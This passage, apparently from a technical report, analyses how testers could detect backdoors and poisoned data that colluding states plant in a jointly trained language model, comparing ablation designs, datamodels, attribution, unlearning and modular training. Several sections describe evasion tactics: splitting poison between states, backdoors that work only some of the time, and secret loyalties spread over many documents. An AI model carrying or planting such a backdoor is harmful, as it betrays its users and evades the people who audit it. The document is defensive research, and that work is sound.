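The remedy is to leave out several states at once. Suppose the testers train many models and toss a coin for each state in each run to decide whether to include its data. About a quarter of the models will lack both F's and G's data, and only those will not respond to the trigger. Every model trained on F's data responds, as does the half of the remaining models that include G's data. Including F's data therefore raises the response rate from 50% to 100%, an average effect of 50 percentage points, and G's average effect is the same. A's average effect is zero, because 75% of the models respond whether or not they include A's data.

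Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments*, found the same redundancy within a single attack. They hid 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, so that a red square made the model give a label the attacker chose. The wrong prediction persisted when they randomly dropped up to half of the training images, and began to weaken only when the model was trained on smaller subsets.

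In a similar test with 20 poisoned images, the researchers retrained the model without one image at a time. Many of the poisoned images had leave-one-out effects nearly as small as those of clean ones. These were single images rather than whole contributions, but they were hard to detect for the same reason that F and G would be.

### Averaging over groups

Let U(S) be the measured behaviour of a model trained on the data of a group S. The average marginal effect of contributor i, as Lin and colleagues define it, is

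$$\text{AME}_i = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\,U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\,\right]$$

Here S is a random group of the other contributors. In the simplest version, each of them joins S with the same probability p. Setting p = ½ amounts to tossing a fair coin for each contributor, and p = 1 gives the ordinary leave-one-out effect.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. For N contributors it is

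$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[\,U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\,\right]$$

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The formula averages i's effect over all groups of the same size, then averages over the sizes. Lin and colleagues show that the Shapley value equals the average marginal effect when p is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each group. Shapley values always add up to the difference between a model trained on everyone's data and one trained on nobody's, while average marginal effects generally do not. Calculating exact Shapley values for eight states would require a model for each of the 256 possible groups.

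The following table compares the measures for contributors A, F and G. Each cell lists their effects in that order, and U is 1 if the backdoor works and 0 if it doesn't.

| The backdoor forms from | Leave-one-out effects | Average marginal effects, p = ½ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| F's data alone | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| F's data or G's data | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ |
| F's and G's data together | 0, 1, 1 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ |
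| Any two of the three | 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Leaving out one state at a time misses the backdoor whenever the remaining states' data still contains enough poison to plant it. The testers can detect these cases from the averages, but the averages are the same whether F and G each planted a complete backdoor or the backdoor needs data from both. The testers can tell which happened by looking at the runs that include only one of the two states.

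They should always make this check, because a backdoor may depend on an honest state's data, as it does on D's in the earlier example of a trigger that switches the model to Finnish. D and F would share the blame equally in the averages, and only the replacement control would show that D is honest.

### Predicting a model from its list of contributors

A datamodel is a fitted function that predicts a trained model's output from which data were included in training. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a linear version:

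$$\hat{U}(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Each weight θ is the amount that one piece of data adds to the output whenever it is present. To find the weights, the testers train models on random groups, record the outputs and choose the weights that minimise the squared prediction errors. If independent coin tosses decide who is in each group, each contributor's weight approaches that contributor's average marginal effect at p = ½ as the number of runs grows.

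Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, to predict from the choice of training images how strongly a classifier would favour the correct label. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of 100 classifiers trained on each half. The datamodels also worked well for subsets unlike those used to fit them. When the researchers removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. They admit they have little justification for why such a simple formula should capture neural network training.

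The testers can use the same pool of trained models to fit a separate datamodel for each candidate trigger, exam or political question. Each new datamodel only requires running more prompts through those models.

### Why random halves need fewer runs

Random groups would be worth using even without the risk of collusion, because every run provides information about all eight states. Suppose for now that the contributions' effects add up, and let σ be the standard deviation between runs, as before. The testers plan n runs so that each state appears in half of them and each pair of states appears together in a quarter.

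To estimate F's effect, they subtract the average of the n/2 runs without F from the average of the n/2 runs with F. Every other state is equally common on both sides, so its effect cancels out. The variance of F's estimated effect is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the testers instead divided the n runs equally among the nine arms of the leave-one-out test, each average would rest on only n/9 runs:

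$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/9} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/9} = \frac{18\sigma^2}{n}$$

The leave-one-out test therefore needs 4.5 times as many runs as leaving out random halves of the contributors to reach the same precision. In the earlier calculation, detecting a loss difference of 0.01 took 162 leave-one-out runs, or 127 with extra runs of the full-data model, whereas random halves would need 36.

The comparison assumes that models trained on half the contributions are no noisier than the others, and that F's effect is the same in both designs. The second assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, because a state's data probably matter more when the model has less other text to learn from. Both honest and tampered contributions may therefore have larger effects in these runs than in the joint model. The testers can keep training the same length by filling the gaps with neutral text, but they would need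 about four times as much of it per run as when they leave out one state.

Including exactly four states in every run would distort the estimates. Including A would leave only three places for the other seven states, so F and G would be present less often. With F and G's shared backdoor, A would appear to reduce the response rate by about 14 points. F and G would still stand out, at 43 points each, but the testers could trust only the differences between states, not the individual figures.

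If the testers know the trigger, they need even fewer runs. In a well-chosen set of 12 balanced runs, exactly three leave out both F and G, and no other pair of states is missing from the same three. If those three runs produce the only clean models, the testers have identified the pair. Leaving out every possible pair in turn would take 28 runs.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) gives another reason to prefer random halves. It reports that training noise can make the same method rank data differently from one run to the next, and proposes the Banzhaf value as a more robust measure. The Banzhaf value, which also comes from game theory, weights every possible group equally, so it equals the average marginal effect at p = ½.

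### When the effects do not add up

According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), the vast majority of attribution methods, which estimate how much each piece of training data influenced an output, treat a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects. This assumption fails for F and G's shared backdoor. The best linear datamodel for the backdoor makes the following predictions.

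| Data included | Actual response rate | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither F nor G | 0% | 25% |
| F only | 100% | 75% |
| G only | 100% | 75% |
| Both F and G | 100% | 125% |

The right two states still stand out, with weights of 50 points each. But the individual predictions are wrong, and one is impossible. A poor fit is therefore evidence that some contributions interact.

The testers can allow for this by adding a term for each pair of states, which changes the prediction only when both states are present. In this example the fitted weights would be 100 points for F, 100 for G and −100 for the pair, and all four predictions would be correct. Eight states form 28 pairs, so the testers would have to estimate 28 pair weights, eight single weights and the constant. That takes at least 37 runs, and considerably more if the behaviour is noisy.

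With few runs, an interaction between two states can also distort the estimate for a third. The testers can guard against this by pairing each run with another that includes exactly the states the first left out. Each pair then has one run with A and one without. F and G are either together in both runs (included in one and omitted from the other) or apart in both. An interaction between them therefore adds equally to the averages with and without A, and cancels out of A's effect. The testers can combine this pairing with a balanced design by using 40 runs instead of 36.

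The near-perfect predictions on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to a joint project. A random half of 50,000 images is much like any other half, but a random half of eight contributions may lack nearly all the Finnish text or most of the programming text. Interactions between whole national contributions, which Ilyas and colleagues did not test, are probably much larger than those between randomly chosen images.

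### Finding poisoned sources among thousands

Lin and colleagues tested the random-group method on whole sources as well as on single images. They grouped handwritten digits by writer, book reviews by customer and photographs by web address, and poisoned a few sources in each set. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned sources that the method flagged.

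| Data | Sources | Poisoned sources | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| Book reviews | 1,000 | 11 | about 2,600 | 99% | 97% |
| Photographs | 5,025 | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78% |

The digit and photograph experiments used fewer models than sources, which ordinary regression can't handle. The researchers therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, assuming that only a few sources matter. To limit false accusations, they also paired each source with a dummy that could not have affected any model. The method flagged a source only if its weight was clearly larger than its dummy's. With only eight contributors and dozens of runs, ordinary regression is enough.

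Regression worked much better than subtracting averages. For the book reviews, the researchers set both methods to find 98% of the poisoned sources. About 98% of the sources that LASSO flagged were poisoned, compared with under 6% for subtraction. The groups were drawn at random, so the other sources did not balance out exactly, whereas they do in a planned design. The models for reviews and photographs were also noisier because the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on each group instead of training from scratch.

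Each of these tests started from a known wrong prediction. The researchers took an input containing their own trigger, saw the model misclassify it and looked for the sources responsible. The testers of a joint model could start this way only after they had found F's trigger or noticed suspicious behaviour. If none of their prompts contains the trigger, leaving out random groups will miss the backdoor, just as leaving out one contributor at a time does.

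The method can separate several attackers once it has an example of an attack to trace. Lin and colleagues placed three triggers in CIFAR-10, each in 20 images. Starting from an image with one of the triggers, the method found 66% to 90% of that attack's training images, and 96% to 97% of the images it flagged came from that attack. A project with two saboteurs could therefore use the same set of models to trace each backdoor separately.

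### How many contributors to include

Mixing inclusion rates can work better than including every group with probability ½. Lin and colleagues mixed rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for groups of digit writers, and recall fell from 79% to 8% when they used p = ½ for every group instead.

This is easiest to understand if each of k colluding states plants a complete backdoor. F's data then make a difference only when the other k − 1 are all absent, so its average effect is

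$$(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With two colluders and p = ½, this is the 50 points calculated above. With three, it is only 25 points, but including each state a quarter of the time would raise it to 56. With ten sources like the poisoned writers, if any one of them were enough, the effect would be 0.2 points at p = ½ and 13 points at p = 0.2.

Small groups have the opposite weakness. If the backdoor forms only when the poison from all k states is present, F's effect becomes p to the power k − 1. With three states, that is about 6 points at p = ¼, compared with 25 at p = ½. Testers who don't know how the attackers divided the poison should therefore mix large and small groups, although this makes the estimates somewhat less precise. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary data, where smaller subsets tended to reveal the influence of large groups of similar images, and larger subsets the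 influence of small groups.

### Looking for the strongest feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues use datamodels to look for poisoned images without starting from a known wrong prediction. They first argue that no method can do this without assumptions, because a backdoor trigger may be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

For example, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in a training set and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat to them. A photographer who liked cats in hats could have produced the same dataset honestly. Some triggers require no tampering with the training data. An attacker can make an ordinary image classifier output "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else.

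The researchers therefore assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is the change from adding one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

They justify the assumption by noting that a successful backdoor makes the model respond to the trigger when it is trained on all the poisoned examples, but not when it is trained on none, so at some point adding one more example must make a large difference. They add that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

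To test this, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and, for each, trained 100,000 classifiers on random subsets of the data. They then fitted a datamodel for every training image, which predicts a classifier's output on that image from which other images were in its training subset. Poisoned images share a trigger, so adding one to the subset strengthens the classifier's response to the others. The detector searches for groups of images that have this effect strongly on one another.

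The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retrained the model. Accuracy on images containing the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

The detector needed smaller subsets in one of the eight cases, where 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the data contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. This measure scored 61 at separating poisoned from clean images, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Using 30% of the data instead raised the score to 99. An attacker who knew the group size could therefore avoid detection by adding more poison, which is another reason to vary the size.

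A joint project could adapt the idea to look for shared poison. Among models trained without F's data, the testers would check whether including G's data made any of F's documents much easier to predict. If both states had planted the same backdoor, F's poisoned documents should show this effect. Honest documents that overlap, such as reports from the same news agency, would show it too, so someone would have to read the flagged documents to tell them apart. Nobody appears to have tried this with language models.

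### Would a careful state plant the strongest feature?

The assumption fits F's gibberish backdoor well, because few honest sets of 250 documents would change a model's output so drastically.

But language data contain many rare features with strong effects, such as the heading from D's court forms in the earlier example. A few hundred articles about a provincial official could supply nearly all of the model's information about that person. A detector that looks for strong features would flag such features along with the backdoor.

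The claim that a stronger natural feature deserves flagging first makes sense for an image classifier, where all triggers that force a wrong label do similar harm. It is less convincing for a language model, whose responses differ more in how dangerous they are. Writing in the style of a Finnish court is harmless, but sending a user's passwords to an attacker is dangerous even if it happens only one time in five.

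A careful state could therefore use a backdoor that works only some of the time. It could also spread a secret loyalty over thousands of varied documents, so that each one added very little, or include harmless phrases with strong effects as decoys. An attacker can't rely on a weakened backdoor when it matters, but a state that wants gradual influence over millions of conversations may not need to. The strongest-feature assumption is thus reasonable for a simple trigger that must work every time, but doubtful for a secret loyalty or a broad bias.

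### Estimating the effects without retraining

Training 100,000 classifiers is possible only because each one is tiny. Several methods try to estimate the same effects from a few models. TRAK takes a handful of trained models and approximates each one near its final parameters with a much simpler model. A known formula gives the effect of removing an example from this simpler model's training data. To make the calculation manageable, TRAK compresses the gradients, which record how the parameters affect each output. It then gives every training example a score.

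Park and colleagues judge such scores by how well they predict the outputs of retrained models. They train models on random subsets of the data, add up the scores of the examples in each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the models' outputs. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score, and a perfect method would score 1. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

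The models used for the estimate can also be much smaller than the model of interest. In their later study of small and large models, Khaddaj and colleagues applied TRAK to image classifiers of many sizes and tested how well the scores predicted the behavior of the largest one. On ImageNet photographs, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they used classifiers 1,000 times smaller.

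However, 0.21 is already a low score. The researchers attribute this partly to the limits of current methods and partly to chance differences between training runs, which no method can predict. Small models gave almost as good an estimate as large ones, but both estimates were poor and would be weak evidence against a state.

These methods may also fail to detect poison. Influence functions, an older technique, likewise estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing one example. When Lin and colleagues tried them on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, only two were among the 190 images with the highest scores. Better approximations might not help much, since the true leave-one-out effects of many poisoned images were also close to zero.

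To score a whole contribution, the testers would have to add up the scores of its documents. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that this ignores interactions and counts near-duplicates repeatedly. They instead score a whole set S by how much more uncertain the model's output would become without it:

$$I(S) = H[f \mid D \setminus S] - H[f \mid D]$$

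D is all the training data, f is the model's output for a particular prompt, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A second copy of a document adds little information, so it adds little to the score. In principle, this makes the method suitable for cases where states collude. Removing F or G alone would lose almost no information, but removing both would lose much more, so the testers could score all 28 pairs of states. The method retrieved poisoned examples in controlled backdoor attacks, but it also has to start from a particular prompt, and it can't show whether a set of data made the behaviour more or less likely.

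In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply attribution to larger language models. They fine-tune many slightly altered copies of a model and record each copy's loss on every training example and on a test question. A training example scores highly if its loss rises and falls with the loss on the question across the copies. They tested this on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 20,000 examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally reduced test performance more than removing those chosen by an earlier method. They also used a version of the method on OpenAI's GPT models, without access to parameters or gradients.

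Pan and colleagues consider retraining infeasible for large datasets and models, and it is when every document needs its own score. The testers of a joint model need only eight scores, though, and a few dozen small runs can produce them. The approximate methods are more likely to be useful afterwards, for deciding which documents to read first in a contribution that the runs have flagged.

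## What the runs cost, and cheaper substitutes

Whether a project can afford a few dozen small runs depends on the size of the models and the amount of text. A common rule estimates the computation needed to train a language model with N parameters on D tokens as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C counts basic arithmetic operations. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller costs but is good enough for a budget. For the joint model it gives

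$$6 \times (13\times10^{9}) \times (260\times10^{9}) \approx 2.03\times10^{22}$$

This is a modest run by current standards. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in three days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about twice the computation the joint model needs, so the same chips could train the joint model in about a day and a half.

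### Four designs and their prices

By the same rule, training a 600-million-parameter model on a sample of 12 billion tokens takes 4.32 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 0.2% of the joint run's compute. Training it on all 260 billion tokens takes 9.36 × 10²⁰ operations, or 4.6%. The table shows the compute needed for four ways of using such models.

| Design | Operations | Share of joint run | What it can detect |
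|---|---|---|---|
| Nine arms with 18 seeds each, on 12-billion-token samples | 162 × 4.32 × 10¹⁹ = 7.00 × 10²¹ | 35% | Sabotage or a broad bias, but not F's backdoor |
| Nine single runs on the whole corpus | 9 × 9.36 × 10²⁰ = 8.42 × 10²¹ | 42% | A backdoor, once the testers have its trigger |
| Nine arms with 18 seeds each, on the whole corpus | 162 × 9.36 × 10²⁰ = 1.52 × 10²³ | 750% | Both |
| Eight runs that each add one contribution to a 12-billion-token base, plus one on the base alone | 8 × 1.60 × 10²⁰ + 4.32 × 10¹⁹ = 1.32 × 10²¹ | 6.5% | A backdoor that one contribution can plant by itself |

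The sampled runs miss F's backdoor because each sample contains only about a dozen of its poisoned documents. The 18 seeds are meant to detect a loss difference of 0.01. A single run can show a backdoor, so the extra seeds are wasted on it. No project would use the compute of seven and a half joint runs to get both kinds of evidence from one set of runs, when it could do the sampled runs and the nine single runs separately with 77% of the compute of one joint run.

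Leaving out a random half of the contributors in each run reduces the compute further, because 36 runs then replace 162. The sampled runs would take about 8% of the joint run's compute instead of 35%, and the repeated runs on the whole corpus would take 166% instead of 750%.

Adding one contribution at a time takes the least compute. Each run uses 44.5 billion tokens, or 3.7 times the usual amount for a model of this size. The nearest tested case is Souly and colleagues' small models, trained on twice the usual amount, so extrapolating to 3.7 times is a much smaller step than extrapolating to the 22 times that the whole corpus requires. But this design can miss poison that F and G have divided between them. The safer version described earlier, with 2-billion-parameter models and equal amounts of trusted text, would take about 31%.

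These shares probably understate chip time, since small models tend to use chips less efficiently. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a 130-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens took about five hours on one A100 chip. That works out at roughly 14% of the chip's peak speed, compared with about 32% for the 7-billion-parameter run by Shi and colleagues. The two runs used different hardware and software, so the gap is only a rough guide.

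### What happens when the joint model grows

If the joint model has N parameters and is trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, an ablation model with n parameters takes n/N of the joint run's compute to train on the whole corpus. Training it on a sample with 20 tokens per ablation-model parameter takes (n/N)². If the joint model is ten times larger and n stays the same, every design takes a much smaller share of the joint run's compute.

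| Design, with 600-million-parameter models | Joint model of 13 billion parameters | Joint model of 130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 162 runs on samples | 35% | 0.35% |
| Nine runs on the whole corpus | 42% | 4.2% |
| 162 runs on the whole corpus | 750% | 75% |
| Eight additions to a base, plus the base | 6.5% | 0.5% |

How much the testers save depends on how far they trust ablation models that are smaller relative to the corpus. The larger corpus has 2.6 trillion tokens, about 217 times the usual amount for a 600-million-parameter model, and nobody has shown that such a model would still learn a backdoor from 250 documents. If the testers instead enlarged the ablation models to 6 billion parameters, to keep the data at 22 times the usual amount, the nine runs would again take 42% of the main run's compute.

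### Starting from a trained model

The testers could train one model on all the data and then fine-tune a copy on each subset, rather than training every model from scratch. With this method, called a warm start, one full-data run followed by eight short runs, each on a tenth as much text, would take about 8% of the joint run's compute instead of 42%.

Lin and colleagues used warm starts for some of their experiments with random groups. Training an image classifier took 108.5 seconds from scratch and 7.9 seconds with a warm start, which is almost 14 times faster. But a warm-started copy has already learned from the poison, so it has to forget whatever the subset leaves out. The researchers therefore used small subsets and set the learning rate high enough to lower most copies' accuracy by roughly 20%, so that the copies would mostly lose the backdoor if their subset contained little or no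 poison.

How well warm starts worked depended heavily on the number of poisoned images. With 50 poisoned images, warm-started models found 78% of them, while the same number of models trained from scratch found 54%. With 20, warm-started models found 0.8% and models trained from scratch found 59%. Using six times as many warm-started models raised their detection rate to 65%, and by the timings above, this would still take less than half the computation of the models trained from scratch.

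Language models may forget more slowly. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in half-trained Pythia models and then continued training on clean text. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly before the clean training, but they faded at different rates depending on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. One initially weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The testers therefore can't calculate how much clean training would clear F's backdoor from a copy.

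It is safer to start from a model trained only on trusted text, because no suspect data has to be removed from it. Na and colleagues trained such a starting model on 42 billion tokens, then continued training separate copies on separate parts of a corpus. They averaged the parameters of several copies to estimate how a model trained on those parts together would perform. On text from outside the corpus, the perplexity of the averaged models correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with that of models trained on the combined data. Averages of 130-million-parameter models also predicted the results of 1.1-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.93. Evaluating all 231 pairs of academic fields this way would take 640 hours on one chip, instead of 2,688.

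The saving would be even larger for a joint project, because eight copies can be averaged in different combinations to approximate models trained on every possible group of states' data. With 600-million-parameter models and a shared stage of 42 billion tokens, the whole set would take about 5% of the joint run's compute. Na and colleagues found that their averages identified the best combinations of data more reliably than the worst. That is useful for detecting sabotage, since the best group of seven should be the one without the saboteur.

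But they measured only perplexity and did not check whether averages of seven copies can be compared with averages of eight. They also don't know how long the copies can train apart before averaging stops working. Their longest separate training used 27 billion tokens, slightly less than one state's contribution. Averaging could also weaken or remove a backdoor in F's copy, which would count for only an eighth of the full average, whereas a model trained on all the data together would have learned the backdoor. The testers should therefore use the averages to look for sabotage and bias, and the eight separate copies to look for backdoors.

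### Unlearning a contribution

Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model without retraining it. Isonuma and Titov used the simplest kind to estimate the effects of their eight pretraining datasets. Training normally moves the parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss L. Their method, UnTrac, moves them the other way on the dataset to be forgotten:

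$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L$$

They then measured how much the model's loss on toxic, biased or false text had changed, and compared the changes with those from real retraining. When the datasets were equal in size, the correlations were 0.42 for toxic text, 0.74 for biased text and 0.31 for false text. A faster variant unlearns the test text and records which datasets the model then predicts worse, so it needs one run of unlearning instead of eight. Its correlations were 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58, but those for biased and false text fell to 0.28 and 0.36 when the datasets differed in size. Most of the older attribution methods did worse, especially on toxic text. With correlations this low, an investigator could use these methods to help choose which contribution to examine first, but not to support an accusation.

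Backdoors are likely to be harder to detect by unlearning. F's poison is a tiny part of its contribution, so unlearning everything F supplied would mostly make the model worse at ordinary language. The backdoor might survive, or it might disappear because the whole model had deteriorated. In that case, unlearning an honest state's data could remove it too.

Unlearning can fail even when the defenders know exactly which data are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) assumes this knowledge, and its success at cleaning image classifiers varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when forgetting 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when forgetting 5,000. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove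 the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget. The researchers conclude that the methods currently offer little benefit over retraining.

### Forecasting the result of a run

A language model might save computation by predicting how a run will end. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with each run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it is perfect. On pretraining runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the best method that only extends the curve.

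In a separate test, the language models could also use information not yet visible in the loss curve. The researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. When told about the change, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that had the lower loss at the time was right in only 46% of pairs.

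Forecasts can also help a developer pick the best of several runs. In a replay of ten sets of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run per set to continue after the first 20% of training. The gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its set was on average at most 1% of the range of final losses in that set. This took about two thirds less computation than finishing every run.

The forecasts are too coarse for testers of a joint model, who need to measure small differences between all nine arms. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the code change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the real increase was 0.116. That error of 0.018 is small for a forecast, but it is larger than the 0.01 effect that the 18 seeds are meant to detect.

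Forecasting is even less suited to backdoors. A model stopped after 20% of its training would have seen only about 50 of F's 250 poisoned documents. The forecaster would have to rely on the description of F's data, which leaves out the poison, and on a loss curve that the backdoor barely affects. The testers could still use forecasts to choose settings before the main runs. They should not rely on forecasts to stop failing runs early, because most monitors caught well under half of the failures when allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs.

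### A separate module for each contributor

The project could also build the joint model so that it can remove a contribution without any retraining. FlexOlmo does this with a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several alternative modules and a router chooses which ones process each token. Shi and colleagues built theirs in three steps:

1. They trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on public text.
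2. For each of seven other datasets, they added a new module beside the public one and trained it on 50 billion tokens of that dataset. The public module and all the shared parts stayed frozen, so each new module learned to work alongside the same model.
3. They put all the modules into one model, without training them together.

If x is the model's internal representation of a token, M_i is a module and r_i(x) is the router's score for it, the layer's output is

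$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \text{softmax}(r(x))_i\, M_i(x)$$

The softmax turns the scores into weights, and only the k modules with the highest scores take part (four of eight in the full model). Each dataset affects only its own module and its own row of the router, so deleting both removes everything the model learned from that dataset. Deleting the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on unrelated tasks.

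In a joint project, this would let the testers switch off any state, pair of states or larger group, and test the real joint model instead of a small substitute. The remaining parameters would stay the same, so the versions would not differ because of training noise. If F and G each planted half of the documents a backdoor needs, the two halves would never train the same module, and the backdoor would probably not form.

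FlexOlmo sacrifices some quality and takes more computation to run. In a test with four modules, it averaged 47.8 points on 24 tasks. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, it covered only half the data and scored 46.3. The full FlexOlmo uses about 20 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as the public model.

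Shi and colleagues did not test FlexOlmo against poisoning or backdoors. It lets data owners train their modules privately and share only the finished weights. A dishonest state could then alter the weights directly, which would give it more ways to hide a backdoor than supplying documents would. The other states also couldn't search that state's text for triggers. A joint project should therefore collect the text and train every module itself.

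The other weakness is an optional final step that adjusts the whole router on public text resembling each owner's data. Each owner's data determine which public text is used, so this step could leave a trace of a contribution in the rest of the router after its module is removed. Skipping the step lowered the full model's average only from 52.4 to 51.3.

Switching off modules doesn't reveal an unknown trigger or separate tampering from honest influence. The results apply only to a model built this way, so a project that trains an ordinary joint model would still need ablation runs.

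### Outvoting the attacker

The defences so far are meant to identify whose data caused a behaviour. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, use records of who supplied what to make a backdoor harmless without identifying the attacker. They trained one image classifier per contributor, using that contributor's labelled images and everyone else's images without labels. The classifiers then voted on how to classify each new image.

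The attacker's false labels reach only one of the classifiers, and the others can outvote it. The others also receive the attacker's images, but not the labels they would need to link the trigger pattern to the wrong class.

The researchers tested this on three image datasets, each divided among five contributors. One to three of the contributors were attackers, who each supplied 10% of the images, all of them poisoned. The table shows accuracy on images containing the trigger when there was one attacker.

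| Dataset | Ordinary training | Contributor-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.8% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 0.5% | 97.6% |

With three attackers, average accuracy on triggered images stayed above 92% on every dataset. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly on the digit dataset and rose on the other two, but the defended system used different classifiers and training methods, so the defence may not have caused the rise.

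The result with three attackers is weaker than it seems. Three of the five contributors were attackers, but each used a different trigger and false label, so any one trigger corrupted only one vote. The researchers did not test attackers who shared a trigger and a label, which would have given them three of the five votes.

Only part of the method applies to language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so F's gibberish documents have no separate labels to remove. The project could still train one model per contribution and combine their predictions, but each model would learn from only an eighth of the data, and running all eight would be expensive.

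Voting would also suppress correct answers that only one honest contributor's model can give. Dawson and colleagues divided their images at random, so every honest contributor's model could recognise every kind of object. National contributions differ far more. If only D's model can handle Finnish, or only one state's model can answer questions about its inheritance law, the others will outvote it just as they would outvote a backdoor.

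One remedy is to give more weight to the model that seems strongest on the subject. Shi and colleagues tested this kind of weighting as a comparison for FlexOlmo. Their version weighted each model by how well it predicted the input text and used the best two. It averaged 47.6 points on the full set of tasks, against FlexOlmo's 52.4. This weighting could be disastrous against an attacker. F's model was exposed to the trigger phrase 250 times in training and the others never were, so it would probably get the most weight exactly when the trigger appears.

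The original idea fits fine-tuning better, because its data consist of separate requests and answers. The project could keep F's requests, discard its answers, and have models trained on the other states' data write new ones. This would remove the false labels from a backdoor that depends on F's answers, much as in the image experiments. The defence would fail if another state had planted the same backdoor, and it would not protect against poison in the pretraining text.

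## Confirming a flagged contribution and reading a clean result

When the test flags F, the probability that F tampered with its data depends as much on how common tampering is as on the test.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose each state has a 2% chance of having tampered. Suppose also that the test catches 30% of the states that tamper (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.625% of honest states, the Bonferroni-corrected error rate for each of eight comparisons. All three inputs are illustrative, and the 2% is a pure guess because nobody knows how often a state would poison a joint model.

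Out of 10,000 such states, 200 would have tampered, and the test would flag 60 of them. It would also flag about 61 of the 9,800 honest states. A flagged state is therefore guilty about half the time:

$$P(\text{tampered}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.02\times0.30}{0.02\times0.30 + 0.98\times0.00625} \approx 49\%$$

A clean result changes the probability of tampering much less. The test misses 140 of the 200 tampering states, so the chance that a state that passes has tampered is still 1.4%, down from 2%. These percentages would be quite different with other inputs.

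| Chance of tampering before the test | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Chance of guilt if flagged | Chance of guilt if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 0.625% | 49% | 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.625% | 19% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 30% | 0.625% | 84% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.625% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.625% | 75% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 11% | 1.5% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the 0.625% covers only false alarms due to chance, and honest contributions also have real effects on the model.

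### Fresh seeds, then replacement text

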